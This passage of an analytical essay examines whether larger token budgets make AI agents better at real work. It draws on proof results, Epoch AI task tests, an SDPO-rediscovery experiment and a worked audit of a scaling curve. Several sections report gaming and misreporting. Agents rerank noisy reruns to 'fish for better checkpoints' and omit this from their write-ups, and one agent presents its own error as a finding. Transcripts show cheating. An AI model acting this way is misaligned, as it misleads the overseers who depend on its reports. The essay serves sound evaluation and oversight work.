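where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

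OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Most mathematicians had expected the opposite answer, so nobody could have trained the model towards this one. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no harness for searching through proof strategies. People chose the problem from a collection of Erdős problems they were using to test the model, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. In the companion paper, Alon, Bloom and colleagues credit the result to the model but give a simplified and somewhat more general proof that people derived from the original. People therefore did a lot to explain and extend the discovery but apparently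 did little to make it.

After the check, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) compared this curve with what independent retries would achieve and found that longer reasoning raised the success rate more. This is good evidence that the extra tokens did more than give the models extra chances. But OpenAI drew the curve for a problem it already knew a model could solve, so it doesn't show what more compute would do on a typical open problem.

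OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the proof's cost or the number of problems in the collection that the model failed to solve. Rybin estimated the cost from a 120-page summary of the model's reasoning. He guessed that the full reasoning was 20 times as long, or at most 2 million tokens. That would cost $100 at $50 per million tokens, or $540 at the price of GPT-5.5 Pro. The estimate covers only the successful run and depends heavily on his guess about the length.

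Rybin also estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro has a 0.4% chance of solving a minor open problem in one try. If the unreleased model succeeded at that rate and cost $100 per problem, each success would cost $25,000 on average, which is still cheap for a famous problem. But Rybin thinks the 0.4% mostly reflects a small share of problems that the model can solve, rather than a small chance on every problem. If so, repeated attempts at one particular problem might never succeed.

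Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who contributed to the companion paper, suggests why long runs help. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, he says that AI systems "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". Few people had looked for a counterexample, and the route to this one was tedious and offered no early sign of success. An agent that can follow such routes has a useful ability, even if a person with unlimited patience could have done the same.

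*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites later, formally verified results: AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. These results are strong evidence of ability, but they don't show how many attempts failed or whether a smaller budget would have been enough.

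Finding unknown flaws in current software is a similar test, because the software's maintainers can confirm flaws that no answer key contains. Their confirmation would be stronger evidence than OpenAI's own account of the flaws GPT-5.6 Sol found in the VulnLMP runs, since a flaw that looks serious to the model's developer may turn out to be harmless. OpenAI also didn't disclose the token budget for those runs, so they can't show how the ability depends on it.

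### Work that people grade

Most paid work is less clear-cut than a proof. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

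In November, Hong (2026) reported results from newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, yet the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

No model met the standard on any task partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Leaving out tasks that AI can already do makes AI look less useful than it is. The 17-point gap is also imprecise because there are so few tasks.

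These tests did not compare budgets, so they can't show directly whether more tokens would have helped. But Hong found that models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that can't tell which of two drafts is better will have trouble improving its work, however many tokens it has.

In one failure from the October round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. No program would have flagged an error, and only someone who understood the experiment's purpose would have seen the mistake.

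The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, and human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of the projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The new tests used stronger harnesses as well as newer models, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from each.

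Staff at AI companies also give agents a lot of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such data with benchmark results and finds that, at 80% success, the time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

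That gap is large enough that benchmark horizons can't be applied directly to these companies' work, but its exact size is uncertain. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of model scores. Employees also tend to assign tasks with unclear goals and missing background, which would slow down a new human colleague too.

### An invention to rediscover

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could each use 3,000 hours of processor time, worth thousands of dollars, to invent a technique that beat a strong baseline. Human researchers had recently invented SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes, but the agents had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

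On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements outside the rules. The method also seems to have copied earlier work that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up. A larger budget would have allowed more reruns, so a curve based on the models' reported scores could have kept rising even if they discovered nothing.

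Owen and Bye also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle.

The comparison sets a high bar for the agents, because SDPO worked well enough to publish and many human researchers with the same processor time would also have failed to find something as good. The experiment also covers only one invention and one budget. It shows that thousands of dollars were not enough for these models on this problem, but it can't show how much another tenfold increase in budget would have added.

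### Getting it right every time

Real work often requires an agent to succeed every time, but a benchmark that counts any success leaves out the failures. Humanity's First Exam tests consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues had 18 models answer every question six times without tools.

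If c of n answers to a question are right, the chance that k answers drawn at random are all right is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k is the chance that all k sampled answers are right, whereas pass@k needs only one right answer. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six answers include a right one. Its pass^4 is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. To score a family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass^4 values of its four questions, which gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

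The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once in 16 tries, but they got all 16 right for an average of 86% of the families. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster on certain questions, so retrying those questions would often repeat the mistake.

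These failure rates are probably higher than users would see on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual human raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured how consistent they would be over repeated tries.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that misreads a picture probably bases all of its later reasoning on that mistake. The questions don't involve tools or long runs, so they are weak evidence about budgets of millions of tokens. But an agent on a long job has to get many simple steps right, and some may involve reading a chart or a screen.

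### Does only checkable work benefit?

One explanation for this mixed record is that high-budget gains carry over to real work that an agent can check but not to work that needs judgement. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The Erdős result fits this explanation, since an agent can find an error anywhere in a proof by checking its steps. The failures on Epoch AI's office tasks fit it too.

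*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on METR's latest tests, which now include longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

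Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people often confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. He cites a benchmark where models and experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy and AI safety, and where models will match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd thinks that checkability is a matter of degree, and that standard training methods still work, though more slowly, on tasks that are harder to check.

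Todd's evidence makes it hard to argue that AI improves only at checkable work. But it compares older models with newer ones, so it doesn't show what one model gains from a larger token budget. New models could get better at legal work every year even if more tokens helped none of them do it. On HealthBench, where answers need medical judgement, budgets hundreds of times larger than usual added almost nothing to scores.

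Some results don't fit the explanation. The agents looking for a rival to SDPO could measure their progress, but the measurements were noisy and the agents exploited the noise. In OpenAI's internal data, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Code is usually easier to check than a judgement about whether training is going well, although the coding tasks may have been harder. The questions about pictures also have definite answers, but a model that has misread the picture can't check its answer by reasoning.

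The explanation works better if "checkable" means checkable by the agent during the run. A larger budget is most likely to help with real work when the agent has a check that is hard to fool and measures what the user wants. Proofs meet this condition unusually well, so they are a poor guide to how larger budgets would affect most other work.

### A worked audit of one curve

An outside tester can check a particular scaling curve for these problems. The hypothetical model, for example, scored 20% with 1 million tokens per task and 60% with 50 million, counting input, output and reasoning. Suppose its developer used 100 public tasks, told the agent when an answer was wrong, and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. The tester wants to know how much of the 40-point rise a user without an answer key would get.

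The tester makes separate runs at the two budgets, tells the agent which budget it has, and fixes the scoring rules in advance. These are invented results for five versions of the test:

| Version of the test | 1 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's original test | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| 100 fresh tasks | 18% | 52% | 34 |
| Fresh tasks, one final answer, no feedback | 17% | 43% | 26 |
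| The same runs, with cheating counted as failure | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| A second harness, with the same rules | 19% | 40% | 21 |

The tester has experts write 100 unpublished tasks and confirm that they are about as hard as the public ones. The score on these tasks still rises by 34 points, so familiarity with the public tasks can't explain most of the rise. With this many tasks, the 6-point drop could be due to chance. A score near 20% at both budgets on the unpublished tasks would probably have meant that the developer had fitted the set-up to the public tasks or that the model had memorised some of the answers.

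Removing feedback and requiring one final answer lowers the score by another 8 points, which had depended on the answer key. If users would have the same check, as programmers often do, the tester should leave the feedback in. If the score had fallen to 20% at the larger budget, the agent would have been able to find right answers but not recognise them.

The tester should also let the agent decline to answer, and count how often it does. METR points out that the success rate among attempted answers isn't enough, because an agent could get a perfect rate by attempting only the easiest tasks. At 50 million tokens, an agent with 43 right answers, 7 wrong and 50 refusals is more useful than one with 43 right and 57 wrong.

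Reviewers who read the transcripts find that 4 of the 43 successes at the larger budget involved cheating, and none of the 17 at the smaller one, so cheating explains 4 points of the rise. The tester counts these runs as failures but reports them separately, because how cheating is counted can change the result a great deal, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers should read the transcripts themselves because an agent's own report may omit something important, as Sol's report on its search for a training technique did.

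The rise in scores is almost the same with a second harness, so it doesn't seem to depend on one harness. A flat curve would have been harder to interpret, because a harness that loses the agent's earlier reasoning can hold back a capable model, as happened on ARC-AGI-3. The tester would have had to check whether runs had ended early or the agent had lost track of its work before concluding that the original gain was specific to one harness.

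**Unsolvable control tasks.** The tester adds 50 tasks that no honest solution can pass, as in *ImpossibleBench*, and reviews them like the others. Any pass that survives review must come from grader error or from cheating that the reviewers missed. Suppose no control task passes at 1 million tokens and one passes at 50 million, a rate of 2%. If the grader wrongly passes ordinary unsolved tasks at the same rate, about 1 of the 39 remaining successes is false, and the rise is about 21 points.

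One pass in 50 is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 11%. At the top of that range, about 7 of the 39 successes would be false and the rise would be about 15 points. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. If 25 tasks succeeded only at the larger budget and 3 only at the smaller one, the 22-point rise would have a margin of error of about ±9 points. The tester can be confident that extra tokens help, but the 21-point gain is only an estimate.

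The audit needs up to 350 runs at the larger budget, 100 for each of the three new sets and 50 for the control tasks. At AISI's estimate of $85 per 100 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, these would cost at most about $15,000, and the runs at 1 million tokens would add about $300. Writing the tasks and reading the transcripts could easily cost more than the runs. A tester who can't afford the whole audit could start with fresh tasks and a single final answer. Those two changes account for 14 of the 18 points by which the rise shrinks between the developer's test and the transcript review.
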